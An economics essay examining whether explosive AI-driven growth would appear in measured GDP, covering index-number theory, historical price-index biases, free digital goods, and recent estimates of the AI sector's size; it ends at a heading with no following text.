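# Would transformative AI show up in measured GDP? The mismeasurement objection to explosive growth

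## What real GDP counts, and what two reports on explosive growth say about it

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a period, usually a quarter or a year. Government statisticians compile it as part of the national accounts, the official system of economic statistics. Economists use its growth as the standard measure of how fast an economy is expanding. Gross world product (GWP) is the combined GDP of all countries.

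Some economists and AI forecasters think that advanced AI could make gross world product grow far faster than it ever has. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defines "explosive growth" as growth above 30% a year. The accompanying blog post, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, compares this with growth of about 3% a year since 1900, which doubles the world economy every 20 to 30 years. At 30%, it would double every two to three years.

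The mismeasurement objection is that even if AI transforms production, official GDP may not show it. Much of what AI produces might be free, or an improvement in quality that statisticians fail to record, or something nobody sells at all. A more radical version is that real GDP is a poor measure of technological change even when statisticians compile it perfectly. Judging either claim requires knowing how real GDP is calculated.

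### From nominal to real GDP

Nominal GDP adds up final production at current prices. Counting only final production avoids counting the same work twice. The price of a bakery's bread already includes the cost of the flour, so the bread counts toward GDP and the flour, an intermediate input, isn't counted separately. Similarly, a household's chatbot subscription is final consumption and enters GDP directly. A tutoring company's payment for the same model is an intermediate input, so it enters GDP only through the lessons the company sells to families.

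Nominal GDP rises when prices rise, even if output stays the same. To remove this effect, statisticians divide spending on each kind of product by a price index, or deflator. If spending on shoes rises by 5% and shoe prices rise by 3%, real output of shoes has grown by about 2%. Real GDP combines these figures for the whole economy.

Products also change, which makes prices hard to compare. Suppose a phone costs $500 both last year and this year, but this year's model is better. If statisticians judge it 25% better, they will record a 20% fall in the price of phones and a 25% rise in real output per phone. If they overlook the improvement, they will record no change in either. Economists call this correction quality adjustment, and a large part of the measured growth in fast-changing products can depend on it.

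GDP also leaves out consumer surplus, the amount buyers would have paid for a good beyond what they did pay. This is harmless for most goods, because GDP is only meant to add up market values. It matters more when a valuable product is free, because GDP then records no spending on it.

### The growth formula

The economist Philip Trammell, of the research group Epoch AI, gives the rule for combining products in a compact form. As Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, writes it for consumption, real growth is

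g = Σᵢ σᵢ gᵢ

where gᵢ is the growth rate of the quantity of good i and σᵢ is that good's share of total spending. A good that takes up a fifth of all spending thus contributes 0.2 percentage points to real growth when its quantity rises by 1%. The same weighting carries over to GDP once investment, government services and trade come in.

Take an economy that produces only translations and haircuts:

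| | Price, year 1 | Quantity, year 1 | Price, year 2 | Quantity, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translations | $10 | 20 | $4 | 40 |
| Haircuts | $10 | 80 | $10 | 80 |

Nominal GDP falls from $1,000 to $960, although people get the same number of haircuts and twice as many translations. With the first year's spending shares, the formula gives real growth of 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 0% = 20%.

The formula is exact only when statisticians track prices and quantities continuously. In practice they observe them at intervals, and the shares change in between, so they must choose which period's weights to use. Start-year weights value both years' quantities at the first year's prices, which gives 20% here. End-year weights use the second year's prices and give 9.1%. The Fisher index, which American statisticians use, is the geometric mean of the two indexes and gives 14.4%.

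Statisticians then repeat the calculation for each new period with updated weights and link the results, a procedure known as chain-weighting. If they kept using one old year's prices, any product whose price had since collapsed would dominate the total. But chain-weighting also means that a product's growth adds less to real GDP as its share of spending falls. Suppose that translations keep doubling every year while their price falls by 60% a year, and that haircuts stay as they are. After ten years people get about a thousand times as many translations, but translations take only 2.6% of spending. Using weights from the start of the year, the next doubling adds 2.6% to real GDP, whereas the first added 20%.

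### Three versions of the objection

People who say that GDP would miss the effects of AI may mean any of three things:

1. The statistics omit or underprice real output. A perfect statistical office would report faster growth than the actual one does.
2. Real GDP need not track technological change, even if a perfect statistical office compiles it.
3. GDP growth is therefore a poor test of whether AI has been transformative.

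In his essay, Trammell distinguishes the claim about omitted output from the claim about the index itself. His "mere measurement issues" include new goods that arrive cheap or free, home production such as cooking, and things without a market price, such as leisure, health or the weather. He also includes two technical problems, the gaps between observations and the power of some buyers to push prices below what a good is worth to them. Statisticians could in principle correct all of these. For a free app, for instance, they could ask users how much money they would accept to give it up and add that amount to output.

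To hide explosive growth, such omissions would have to be very large and keep growing as a share of output. Statistics that always miss the same tenth of output still get the growth rate right. If true output grew by 30% a year and statisticians recorded 3%, then after ten years true output would be about 14 times its starting level and recorded output about 1.3 times. The accounts would then include only about a tenth of true output.

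What Trammell calls the "deep issue" would remain after every such repair. The growth formula yields a consistent measure of how well off people are if they all have the same tastes and those tastes are homothetic, meaning that people spend the same shares of their budget on each good however rich they become. Nobody thinks tastes are literally like this, since the poor spend a far larger share of their income on food. When the assumption fails, measured GDP can depend on the order in which goods became abundant, and an invention that benefits everyone can lower the growth rate. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, distinguishes this problem from the familiar complaint that GDP leaves out consumer surplus. In the paper's example, the new good first appears at a price just high enough that nobody buys it, so there is no surplus to miss, yet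 GDP growth still slows.

The third claim is about inference, and either of the other two could support it if the effect were large enough. It matters in practice because people use growth forecasts as proxies for other things. Trammell reports that some of those who asked him about AI and growth really wanted to know whether AI would upset the balance of power between states or threaten human survival. He also suggests that legislators might pass laws that take effect only when some economic index crosses a threshold, and a badly chosen index would trigger them at the wrong time or never. But he grants that AI's effect on GDP is much easier to model and forecast than its effect on "the value of the future", and he does not think the two are wholly unrelated.

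### Davidson: growth as the definition

Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but this definition doesn't specify how to recognise it. Davidson uses a more precise definition from a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, which defines transformative AI as AI that drives gross world product (GWP) to grow by roughly 20–30% a year.

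Under Cotra's definition, AI counts as transformative only if GDP grows fast. An AI system that ended most diseases and did most office work would not qualify if GWP grew by 5% a year. Davidson's reason for writing the report depends on this link between transformative AI and growth. He argues that if economics gave strong grounds to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100, one could rule out both explosive growth and transformative AI before then. That inference is valid under Cotra's definition. If transformative AI is instead defined by its capabilities or its effect on people's lives, the inference also requires showing that the change would appear in GDP.

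Davidson mostly takes that step for granted. In his glossary, he describes GDP as the total stuff produced in a region, "with each thing weighted by its price", without specifying which year's price. He notes that economists interpret the output of growth models as GDP or GWP. In Appendix A, he considers fourteen objections to explosive growth, including limits to automation, diminishing returns to research and the fact that no country has ever grown at anything like 30%. None of them is about mismeasurement of future output. The one objection about data quality concerns the unreliable estimates of ancient GWP that some models use to extrapolate future growth.

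The closest he comes is a remark in reply to the economist William Nordhaus, who had looked for signs of a coming acceleration in American data and found few. Davidson cites 2017 work by Erik Brynjolfsson suggesting that economic effects lag decades behind a technology's potential and that national statistics could underestimate its longer-term impact. He concludes that disappointing past figures should not rule out optimism about technology. He is using mismeasurement to defend the forecast against present data, but it also affects the forecast itself. If statistics underestimate AI's impact in the future too, true growth would have to be well above 30% before measured growth reached that figure.

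In a footnote to the report, Davidson says that Anton Korinek, an economist who reviewed a draft, raised the possibility that a "virtual AI economy" might grow at 30% a year while the human economy it interacts with does not. Davidson calls this intriguing but does not discuss it further. Whether GWP would include such growth depends on what is bought and by whom. Services that AI firms bought from one another and used up would be intermediate inputs, and would add nothing to GDP beyond the value of the final products they helped to make. New data centres would count as investment, and so as final output. In Korinek's scenario, GDP could therefore omit some of the activity in a fast-growing part of the economy even if statisticians made no errors.

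Davidson expects signs of explosive growth to appear before it registers in any country's GDP. He thinks data on the economic value of machine learning would give the earliest warning, followed by broader measures such as wages and capital's share of income, and finally GDP growth itself. That would make GDP a late indicator, but not necessarily an inaccurate one. He also observes that farming's productivity gains stopped affecting GDP much once food took a small share of spending, but he treats this as a bottleneck on growth rather than a flaw in GDP as a measure.

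Davidson's probability estimate also has no separate factor for the chance that production explodes and GDP fails to reflect it. He puts the chance of explosive growth at about 30%, defining it here as a period of more than ten years, beginning before 2100, in which GWP per person grows by over 30% a year. He bases this on three probabilities: about 45% that a "virtual worker", meaning AI that can do anything a top-quality human could do remotely, arrives by 2080; 80% that such AI tends to produce explosive growth; and 75% that no unforeseen bottleneck gets in the way. In setting the 80%, he allows for the possibility that no existing theory fits a fully automated economy, and a reader could place the worry about mismeasurement there. He stresses that the figures are unstable and that on another day he might say 15% or 60%.

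### Trammell and Korinek: substitution as the definition

Trammell and Korinek had meanwhile written a survey of the economic theory. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, which they revised in September 2025, define transformative AI by what it can do in production. Their starting point is an economy whose output depends on machines and workers:

Y = Y(AK, BL)

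Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labor, and A and B measure how productive technology makes capital and labor. Today capital and labor complement each other, so adding machines without workers to run them soon adds little output. AI is transformative, in their sense, if it makes capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own. Under almost any standard assumptions, growth then accelerates radically, essentially because machines can build more machines.

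The acceleration is a result of the model, not part of the definition. An economist could in principle establish that machines had become good substitutes for workers by studying factories and offices, without looking at GDP growth. Transformative AI of this kind could therefore exist without showing up in official statistics, which Cotra's definition does not allow. The survey's definition has changed over the years. In the original abstract, Trammell and Korinek called AI transformative if it broke one or both of two long-standing regularities: stable growth in output per person and a stable share of income going to labor. By that standard, too, AI could be transformative without changing growth, if it changed labor's share of income.

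The survey has no section on measurement, and the issue hardly arises because nearly all of its models have a single output, Y. A single good's share of spending is always 100%, so the growth formula reduces to that good's growth rate. Trammell and Korinek consider one variant in which machines and consumer goods come from different production processes. Here the stock of machines can grow without labor, while consumption grows at only a fraction α of that rate, where α is the weight of capital in making consumer goods. If α were one third and the machine stock grew by 30% a year, consumption would grow by 10%. Real GDP growth would then depend on the share of total spending that went to investment, which is the simplest form of the weighting problem. Trammell and Korinek set the variant aside because it relies on a special case.

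The 2025 revision of Trammell and Korinek's paper discusses a "software-only singularity", in which AI takes over research and development and improves itself while ordinary production changes little. They see in this a potential for rapid acceleration "beneath conventional economic indicators". They also write that the theory predicts "minimal advance warning" in such indicators, so the absence of visible effects today does not rule out drastic change soon.

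This supports the claim that GDP growth is a poor test, but only for a while. In the scenario they describe, the new capability has not yet reached the production of goods and services, so GDP stays flat even if every deflator is correct. Once it reaches production, their models imply that output grows very fast. If GDP kept growing at ordinary rates long after machines had demonstrably replaced workers, that would count against the models or the assumption that real GDP behaves like Y.

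The earlier and longer version of the survey does not fill the gap. The Global Priorities Institute (2021), then a research centre at Oxford, presented it under the title *Economic growth under transformative AI* as a study of output growth, wages and the labor share. It covers AI in standard production functions, in models that divide work into tasks, and in models that explain productivity growth, but has no section on measurement. The introduction does contain a related caution. Some analysts had estimated the future importance of AI from the sums that firms spend on developing it. The paper objects that such estimates may be far too low if the technology has large effects on people who neither pay for it nor sell it. It gives the example of the atomic bomb, whose importance nobody could have judged from the cost of the Manhattan Project. This objection to judging a technology by research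 spending resembles the complaint that GDP omits unpriced benefits, but the paper does not extend it to GDP.

The survey and Trammell's own later writing differ somewhat on how well growth serves as a proxy for AI's other effects. The 2025 revision notes that both those who fear catastrophe from AI and those who doubt it treat its capacity to produce radical growth as a proxy for its capacity to do damage, and calls this "a reasonable heuristic". In his February 2025 post, Trammell accepts the proxy only "to some extent", and writes that he used to think and argue that the two were much more tightly linked than he would now say.

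## Evidence from earlier technologies: how much output the statistics missed

New products were hard for statisticians to measure long before AI, so economists can check the first version of the objection, that the accounts omit or underprice real output, against earlier technologies whose effects are already on record. Some have tried to value free services, while others have re-examined the price indexes for products people paid for.

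### Free services

Facebook is free to its users, and its advertising revenue enters GDP only indirectly, through the prices of the products it advertises. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *GDP-B*, propose a companion to GDP that adds the value of free and new goods to the people who use them. The 2023 manuscript of the article works through the case of Facebook:

1. In 2016 and 2017 the researchers offered 2,885 American Facebook users a choice between keeping the service and giving it up for a month in return for money. Each person saw one sum, drawn at random from twelve between $1 and $1,000.
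2. They put into effect the choice of one participant in every 200, and monitored Facebook for 30 days to check that anyone who took the money stayed away. Participants therefore had a reason to answer honestly.
3. From the share of people who refused each sum, they estimated the payment at which half of users would quit. It was $42.17 a month (with a 95% confidence interval of $32.53 to $54.47), or about $506 a year.
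4. They multiplied this by 202 million American users and added the result, $102 billion, to nominal GDP for 2017. For 2003, before Facebook's launch, they added nothing.
5. They removed inflation with the official GDP deflator.

Real GDP grew by 28.82% between 2003 and 2017. Including Facebook raises that to 29.50%, which adds about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

A second version of the calculation treats Facebook's arrival as a fall in price. Because the Facebook of 2017 wasn't available in 2003, the researchers gave it a 2003 price just high enough to leave it with no users. Extending their demand curve to that point gave a price of $2,152 a year in 2003 dollars, which implies that Facebook added 0.11 points a year to growth. The estimate is sensitive to which survey offers are included. The researchers left out the $1 and $1,000 offers because a few careless answers at the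 extremes can distort the curve. Including them raises the price to $8,126 and the contribution to growth to nearly 0.4 points a year.

In conference slides also titled *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson (2025) looks beyond Facebook to 24 categories of digital service. The very preliminary results, from surveys of about 33,000 Americans, put the surplus at $900 a month, around 18% of average income. The calculation allows for people switching between services within a category, such as two map apps, but not between categories, such as social media and news, so the total could be too high or too low. If this surplus had grown from nothing to 18% of income in twenty years, leaving it out would have lowered measured growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year.

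British researchers used a different method and got a smaller figure. The economist Rebecca Riley describes the method, developed by Paul Schreyer of the OECD, in *It's Time to Modernize Measures of Growth* (2025). It treats households as producers that combine social media with their own time and equipment to make leisure services for themselves, much as they combine groceries and an oven to make dinner. A preliminary estimate puts the value of these services at 8% of the UK's nominal GDP.

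Hulten and Nakamura (2020), in *Expanded GDP for Welfare Measurement in the 21st Century*, add to GDP the gains people make from using their purchases more efficiently. In their example, a free app steers drivers around traffic jams. Drivers arrive sooner, but GDP falls because they buy less fuel. They call this "output-saving" innovation and measure it by the amount of money that would have made consumers equally better off. They conclude that this expanded GDP probably grew faster than real GDP over the three decades before they wrote.

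It is debatable how much of this is missing output. GDP measures production, and no firm produced a driver's saved half-hour for sale. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept this point and say it is the reason for having a second measure. They add that, in Schreyer's view, unmeasured production in the home matches the unmeasured consumption. The valuations may also be too high. Brynjolfsson's slides cite Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who attribute 31% of social media use to a lack of self-control, and the payment people demand for giving up a habit may overstate how much it benefits them. Even a perfect survey would not solve the index problem that Trammell calls the deep issue.

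Two members of the GDP-B team have since asked the same kind of question about generative AI. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025), a post on the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics, quotes their finding that users wanted an average of $98 to go without it for a month, or about $97 billion a year across 82 million American users. That was 0.33% of American GDP in 2024.

### New and better goods

Products that people buy do enter GDP, but statisticians may still get their prices wrong, often because they add new products to price indexes late. Mobile phones went on sale in the United States in 1983, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics did not add them to the consumer price index (CPI) until 1998. *Cellular Telephone, New Products, and the CPI* (Hausman 1999) estimated how demand for mobile service varied with its price, worked out the price at which nobody would have subscribed, and treated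 the launch as a fall from that price. The official index for telecommunications services rose by about 1.0% a year between 1988 and 1996, while Hausman's corrected index fell by about 1.3% a year, so the official index overstated annual price growth by about 2.3 points. If telecoms took 2% of spending, this error would have lowered measured growth in total consumption by only about 0.05 points a year.

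Statistics can also miss output when one product takes over the function of another. Suppose people used to buy a $200 camera and a $200 phone, and now buy a $200 phone with a camera in it. Spending halves, and unless statisticians adjust for the extra feature, real output appears to halve too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics began making such adjustments for phones only in January 2018. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked participants in a Dutch university laboratory for the smallest payment they would accept to have their phone cameras sealed for a month, using a lottery to encourage truthful answers. From this they estimate that better smartphones add about 0.63 percentage points a year to growth in GDP-B. This is several times the figure for Facebook, but the sample doesn't represent the Dutch or American population.

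Studies of single products can't show how far off the whole index is. Mark Bils's *Measuring the Growth from Better and Better Goods* (2004) covers a wider group, vehicles and consumer electronics. Buyers kept moving to newer models despite their higher prices, which suggests that they were worth the extra money. Bils concluded that the quality of durable goods had risen by at least 5.8% a year since 1988, more than twice the rate implied by the CPI.

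The longest record comes from Sears, whose mail-order catalogs listed much of what American households bought. Verónica Bäcker-Peral and Benjamin Wittenbrink of MIT have used 5.1 million of these listings to build a price index for consumer goods from 1900 to 1990. According to the abstract in *Cataloging Growth* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, they used language models to extract the details of each product and turned its description into a long list of numbers. They then modeled how prices depended on those numbers. This lets them estimate what a product of a given quality would have cost in different years, even after Sears stopped selling it.

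City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) gives an example from the study. In 1922, $5.98 bought a plaid gingham dress. In 1925 it bought a silk and wool dress with embroidered sleeves, and by 1928 an all-silk dress with a more ornate cut.

With standard deflators, real consumption of goods grew 10.3-fold over the 90 years, or 2.6% a year. With the new index it grew 39-fold, or 4.2% a year, a gap of about 1.5 points. The study covers only goods, so the gap for all output would be smaller if the deflators for rent, haircuts and medical care were more accurate than those for goods. The method also relies on what sellers chose to write about their products.

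The gap was largest before the Second World War. In the standard figures, goods consumption grew more slowly before 1945 than in the decades after, but the new index shows the opposite. Growth had appeared to speed up when it actually slowed down, because the bias shrank after the war.

Dora Costa (2001) also found that the bias varied, but placed it in different decades. She used the fact that families spend a smaller share of their budget on food as they get richer. If families in two different years have the same official real income, but the later ones spend a smaller share of it on food, they are probably richer than the official figures indicate. By this method, the CPI was almost exactly right between 1888 and 1919. It overstated inflation by 0.7 percentage points a year from 1919 to 1935, 0.4 in the 1960s, 2.7 from 1972 to 1982, and 0.6 from 1982 to 1994. For the years before 1919,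 the catalog study found a large error and Costa found almost none, though her index covers services as well as goods.

City Journal also describes a paper by two Stanford economists who infer living standards from how much people will pay to reduce their risk of death, rather than from price indexes. They find that lifetime utility may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, while conventional calculations imply roughly a doubling. They warn that small changes in their inputs can alter the result dramatically. Lifetime utility also covers much that GDP was never meant to include.

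### The productivity slowdown as a test

Output per hour in the United States grew much more slowly after 2004 than in the decade before, just as smartphones and social media were spreading. If statisticians were missing the benefits of digital technology, the slowdown might have been an illusion. According to the mismeasurement objection, an AI boom would similarly look like ordinary growth or worse in the official figures. Two papers tested whether mismeasurement explained the post-2004 slowdown.

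David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, recalculated productivity with better price indexes for computers, communications equipment and other information technology. The official indexes understated the progress of this hardware both before and after 2004, but the error reduced measured growth more in the earlier period, when American factories made more of it. Correcting the error therefore made the slowdown in output per hour slightly larger. The three economists class the benefits of free services as gains in how people use their own time, outside market production, and estimate that these gains were too small to make up for the slower growth in the market economy.

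Chad Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, started from the size of the hole. Had productivity kept growing at its earlier rate, the United States would have been producing about $3 trillion a year more by 2015. Syverson carried out four tests of whether that output existed and the statistics had missed it:

- Productivity slowed in dozens of countries. If digital goods were the cause of the mismeasurement, the slowdown should have been worse where people made or used more of them. Syverson found no such relationship.
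- Published estimates of the consumer surplus from internet technologies fell far short of $3 trillion.
- For the industries that make and service digital technology to account for even a modest part of the missing output, their true growth would have to have been several times what the statistics recorded.
- Total income in an economy should equal total output. If firms were paying workers to make things they then gave away, measured income would exceed measured output. It did, but the gap opened before the slowdown, and it came from unusually high profits, not from wages.

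Newer work weakens the second of these tests. If Brynjolfsson's preliminary estimate of $900 a month holds for each of roughly 260 million American adults, the surplus is about $2.8 trillion a year, close to the sum Syverson was looking for. However, the estimate dates from a decade later and includes search, email and online shopping, which were already popular before 2004. It also doesn't explain why countries with little digital industry slowed as much as others.

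In one case, better measurement did shrink a slowdown. Riley reports that Richard Heys and collaborators found a sharp fall in the quality-adjusted price of British telecommunications services. Accounting for this fall, along with other improvements in method, reduced the estimated slowdown in UK productivity growth in the decade after 2008 by a quarter of a percentage point.

### How large a hidden bias would have to be

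In 2013 American statisticians began to count research and development and artistic originals as investment. According to Hulten and Nakamura, this raised measured GDP by 3% to 4%. Omitting such output distorts measured growth only if its share of total output changes.

A constant error in the deflator lowers measured growth by the same amount every year. Suppose statisticians always understate growth by 1.5 percentage points, as the standard deflators did for goods in the Sears study. If true growth then jumps from 3% to 30%, measured growth rises from 1.5% to 28.5%, and the acceleration is still obvious. The bias could hide the acceleration only if it grew along with true growth.

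Growth in nominal GDP is growth in real output multiplied by growth in prices. For 30% real growth to appear as 3%, the deflator must therefore overstate price growth by 26% a year (1.30/1.03 = 1.26). If official inflation were 2%, true prices would have to be falling by about 19% a year without statisticians noticing. If free services were the cause instead, they would have to make up the nine-tenths of output missing from the accounts after ten years. That would make them worth more than nine times measured GDP, compared with 8% of GDP in the British estimate.

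The historical biases are all far smaller than this. The largest for a broad index is Costa's estimate of 2.7 points a year in the 1970s, about a tenth of what would be needed, and most of the others are below two points.

Comparing them directly may be unfair, since growth in those years was slow and there was less to miss. Broda and Weinstein's *Product Creation and Destruction* (2010) gives some reason to expect larger errors in a boom. It found that 30 cents of each additional dollar of consumption goes on new, higher-quality goods that conventional price indexes leave out, so the bias rises with spending. One can allow for this by assuming that statisticians miss a constant proportion of growth. The standard deflators in the Sears study captured a little under two-thirds of growth. At that rate, 30% growth would appear in the accounts as about 18%. With the much wider gap in the Stanford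 paper, it would appear as about 12%. Both figures are below Cotra's 20–30% threshold for transformative AI but several times the world economy's normal growth rate. For measured growth to be as low as 3%, statisticians would have to miss nearly nine-tenths of actual growth.

Errors of 26% a year are quite possible for a single product. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) cites an OECD index in which the quality-adjusted price of AI models fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 58% a year. But under the growth formula, the error in GDP growth equals the product's error multiplied by its share of final spending. If AI services took 1% of spending and the deflator missed their price fall completely, measured growth would be too low by about a percentage point. For the same error to hide explosive growth, households, governments and investors would have to spend about a quarter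 of their money on AI. Korinek and McKelvey argue that AI differs from the earlier technologies, and the difference should show up in the AI sector's output.

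## Evidence from the AI sector: what shows up in GDP so far

So far AI appears in American GDP mainly as investment in data centers. Imported chips, such as those made in Taiwan, add nothing on balance, because statisticians count them as investment and then subtract them as imports.

Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Faster investment was the main reason. BEA had first estimated 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to consumer spending, software and the AI buildout.

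Growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter. Brown's chart shows 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth, and BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives 2.1% for the first quarter of 2026. The last four quarters average about 2.2%. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% over the same period, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annualized 3.6% for the third quarter alone. That figure dates from before BEA raised its GDP estimate.

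BEA also adds up the incomes people and firms earn from production, and Syverson looked for missing output in that total. In the third quarter real income grew by 4.4%, almost exactly as fast as GDP, so his test shows no sign of missing output. But the test can't detect unmeasured improvements in quality, because neither total would include them.

### Nordhaus's tests

GDP growth may be a late signal, so Nordhaus, whose search for signs of acceleration Davidson discussed, looked for earlier ones. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, set out seven things that should happen as an economy approaches explosive growth driven by information technology:

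| Expected sign | Finding | Does it depend on deflators? |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing | Yes |
| Wages grow faster | They did not | Yes |
| Capital goods become much cheaper | Prices fell slowly, except for computers | Yes, the test is itself about a price index |
| The capital stock grows relative to output | It was slowly shrinking | Yes, when measured in real terms |
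| Consumers shift their spending toward goods that get cheaper fastest | They did not | Partly: spending shares need no deflator, but price trends do |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | It was rising by about half a point a year | No |
| Information technology's share of the capital stock approaches 100% | It was rising slowly | Only to revalue old equipment |

The last two signs pointed toward explosive growth, but at the rates Nordhaus found, it would still be about a century or more away. These two signs also depend least on deflators. Bad price indexes might explain why productivity growth looks slow, but not why capital's share of income has risen so little. If machines were replacing workers on a large scale, we would expect machine owners to receive a much larger share of the dollars the economy pays out.

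This check also has a gap, because a technology whose price collapses may earn its owners little, and its share of income then stays small however much people use it.

Trammell and Korinek report that extending Nordhaus's analysis to 2025 does not change his conclusions. One of them examined the supply chains for robots and computer equipment and found little evidence of explosive growth that starts with machines building machines. American spending on information-processing equipment was about $0.5 trillion in 2024, still under 2% of GDP.

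### Measuring AI as a single sector

The national accounts spread AI across cloud computing, software, professional services and other industries. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, combine this activity into one estimate. They started from electricity use because AI companies publish little about how much computing they do. They estimated the hours of chip use from projections of the power used by American AI data centers and data on which chips those centers run and how much power each draws. They then multiplied these hours by the lowest contract price for renting each type of chip to estimate spending. Another estimate, based on worldwide chip sales and largely separate data, showed even faster growth in spending.

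They then divided the computing between training, which creates new models, and inference, which runs existing models for users. There is hardly any data on this, so they assumed an even split.

Korinek and McKelvey then estimated the price of what inference produces, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The data grouped models into tiers by their scores on standard tests and listed the lowest price in each tier per token, the fragment of a word by which AI companies charge. That price fell by about 97% a year. But models' answers to test questions also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of a complete answer fell by 94%. A dollar bought about 16 times as many answers as a year earlier. Spending on inference also grew about 2.4-fold a year, so real inference output grew about 39-fold.

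If the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year, as one estimate suggests, then real training output grew almost ninefold a year.

Finally, they imagined that all AI activity took place on an island that traded with the human economy. The island's GDP, or "AI GDP", is the computing used for training, which they count as investment, plus revenue from AI services, minus the electricity and human labor the island imports. For 2025 that is $110 billion plus $164 billion minus $23 billion, or $251 billion.

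| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| Computing, in millions of Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent | 1.1 | 3.4 | 10.7 |
| Nominal AI GDP | $42 billion | $102 billion | $251 billion |
| Real AI GDP (2023 = 100) | 100 | 2,700 | 74,445 |

Nominal AI GDP grew by about 145% a year and real AI GDP by about 2,600%. In 2023 dollars, AI GDP in 2025 comes to $31 trillion, more than the nominal GDP of the United States. Buyers plainly did not get that much value from AI. The figure is so large because it values 2025 output at 2023 prices, which were much higher, and hardly anyone would have bought so much AI at anything close to those prices.

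### Why so little of this reaches headline GDP

Most AI output is an intermediate input. If a software company gets 16 times as much from its AI subscription, GDP rises only if the company then produces more or better software, or if it needs fewer workers and those it no longer needs produce something else. If statisticians measure the software correctly, mismeasuring the AI doesn't change total GDP, only how much of it they attribute to each industry. They mismeasure GDP when they miss improvements in final products, including the AI that households buy directly.

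The other reason is that prices fall nearly as fast as output rises. Nominal AI GDP grew by $148 billion in 2025, about 0.5% of American GDP. Korinek and McKelvey compare this to semiconductors, whose share of the economy stayed small and fairly stable through decades of enormous improvement. They add that rising prices for computing and rapid growth in business use could weaken the pattern in future.

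As an upper bound, they assume that all the quality improvement they measured passed directly into final output. American growth would then have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025, which would still leave it far below 30%.

When a product changes this fast, the result depends heavily on the index formula. As an illustration, suppose that the American economy is $30 trillion, only AI changes, and all AI GDP is final output. Real AI GDP grew 27.6-fold in 2025.

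- With start-year weights, the extra output is worth 26.6 times $102 billion, or $2.7 trillion. That adds 9.1 points to growth.
- With end-year weights, the output of 2025 is worth $251 billion and that of 2024 only $9 billion. The difference, $242 billion, adds 0.8 points.
- The Fisher index adds 4.9 points.

A gap this wide means a year is too long an interval for comparing prices. If AI's price and quantity changed smoothly, and statisticians updated the weights every quarter, the Fisher index would add only about 2 points. The upper bound is therefore probably too high, even if its assumptions about quality are right.

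If AI grew at the same rates for another year, though, it would reach about 2% of GDP, and its possible contribution would more than double.

### How far to trust the 94%

The estimated fall in prices depends on test scores, and Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between scores and economic usefulness is uncertain. Someone who wants a recipe gains little from a model's ability to solve hard mathematics problems. Many users pay for more powerful models than their tasks need, and others use AI for jobs that were barely worth doing.

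Other ways of adjusting for quality give much slower price declines. The OECD index fell by 58% a year, so a dollar bought about 2.4 times as much each year, compared with 16 times in Korinek and McKelvey's series. The estimated contribution to growth depends more on the choice of price index than on any other assumption. If the price of everything in AI GDP fell at the OECD's rate, the Fisher index would add about 1.2 points to growth in 2025 instead of 4.9.

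The even split between training and inference matters less. Real training output grew almost ninefold and real inference output 39-fold, so any split would give extraordinary growth. The dollar figures also rest on rough assumptions. Korinek and McKelvey hold the rental price of each type of chip constant over time, set revenue from AI services at 1.5 times the cost of inference, and assume stable profit margins for AI companies. Errors in these assumptions could considerably change the sector's estimated size, but the sector would have to be many times larger to hide explosive growth.

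### Free chatbots

Revenue figures leave out free use of AI. Korinek and McKelvey's method counts it, because a data center uses electricity whether or not the user pays. But the method values free answers at the cost of the computing, and they may be worth much more to users.

The GDP-B researchers estimated from a survey that generative AI was worth the equivalent of 0.33% of American GDP to its users in 2024. If nearly all of this value appeared in the two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, leaving it out lowered measured growth by about 0.16 percentage points a year. Adding this estimate to the upper bound above would count some of the same use twice.

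### What statistical agencies have done

The System of National Accounts, the international rules for measuring GDP, has counted research and development as investment since 2008, and spending on training models fits that category. The 2025 edition classes AI systems as a type of software and recommends that countries show them separately. That would make AI easier to find in the accounts without changing total GDP.

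Korinek and McKelvey want statistical agencies to publish a satellite account for AI, a set of supplementary tables outside headline GDP. BEA has produced one for the digital economy. They worry that this could take too long, because agencies took decades to start counting research as investment after it was first proposed. They argue that a finance ministry using conventional data to project tax revenue ten years ahead will underestimate the chance that AI erodes taxable wages.

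A satellite account would leave real GDP unchanged, whereas changing the deflators would alter it. Statistical agencies are cautious about changing deflators. According to Korinek and McKelvey, the agencies treat quality-adjusted price falls of even 20–30% a year as outliers.

### If AI replaces workers

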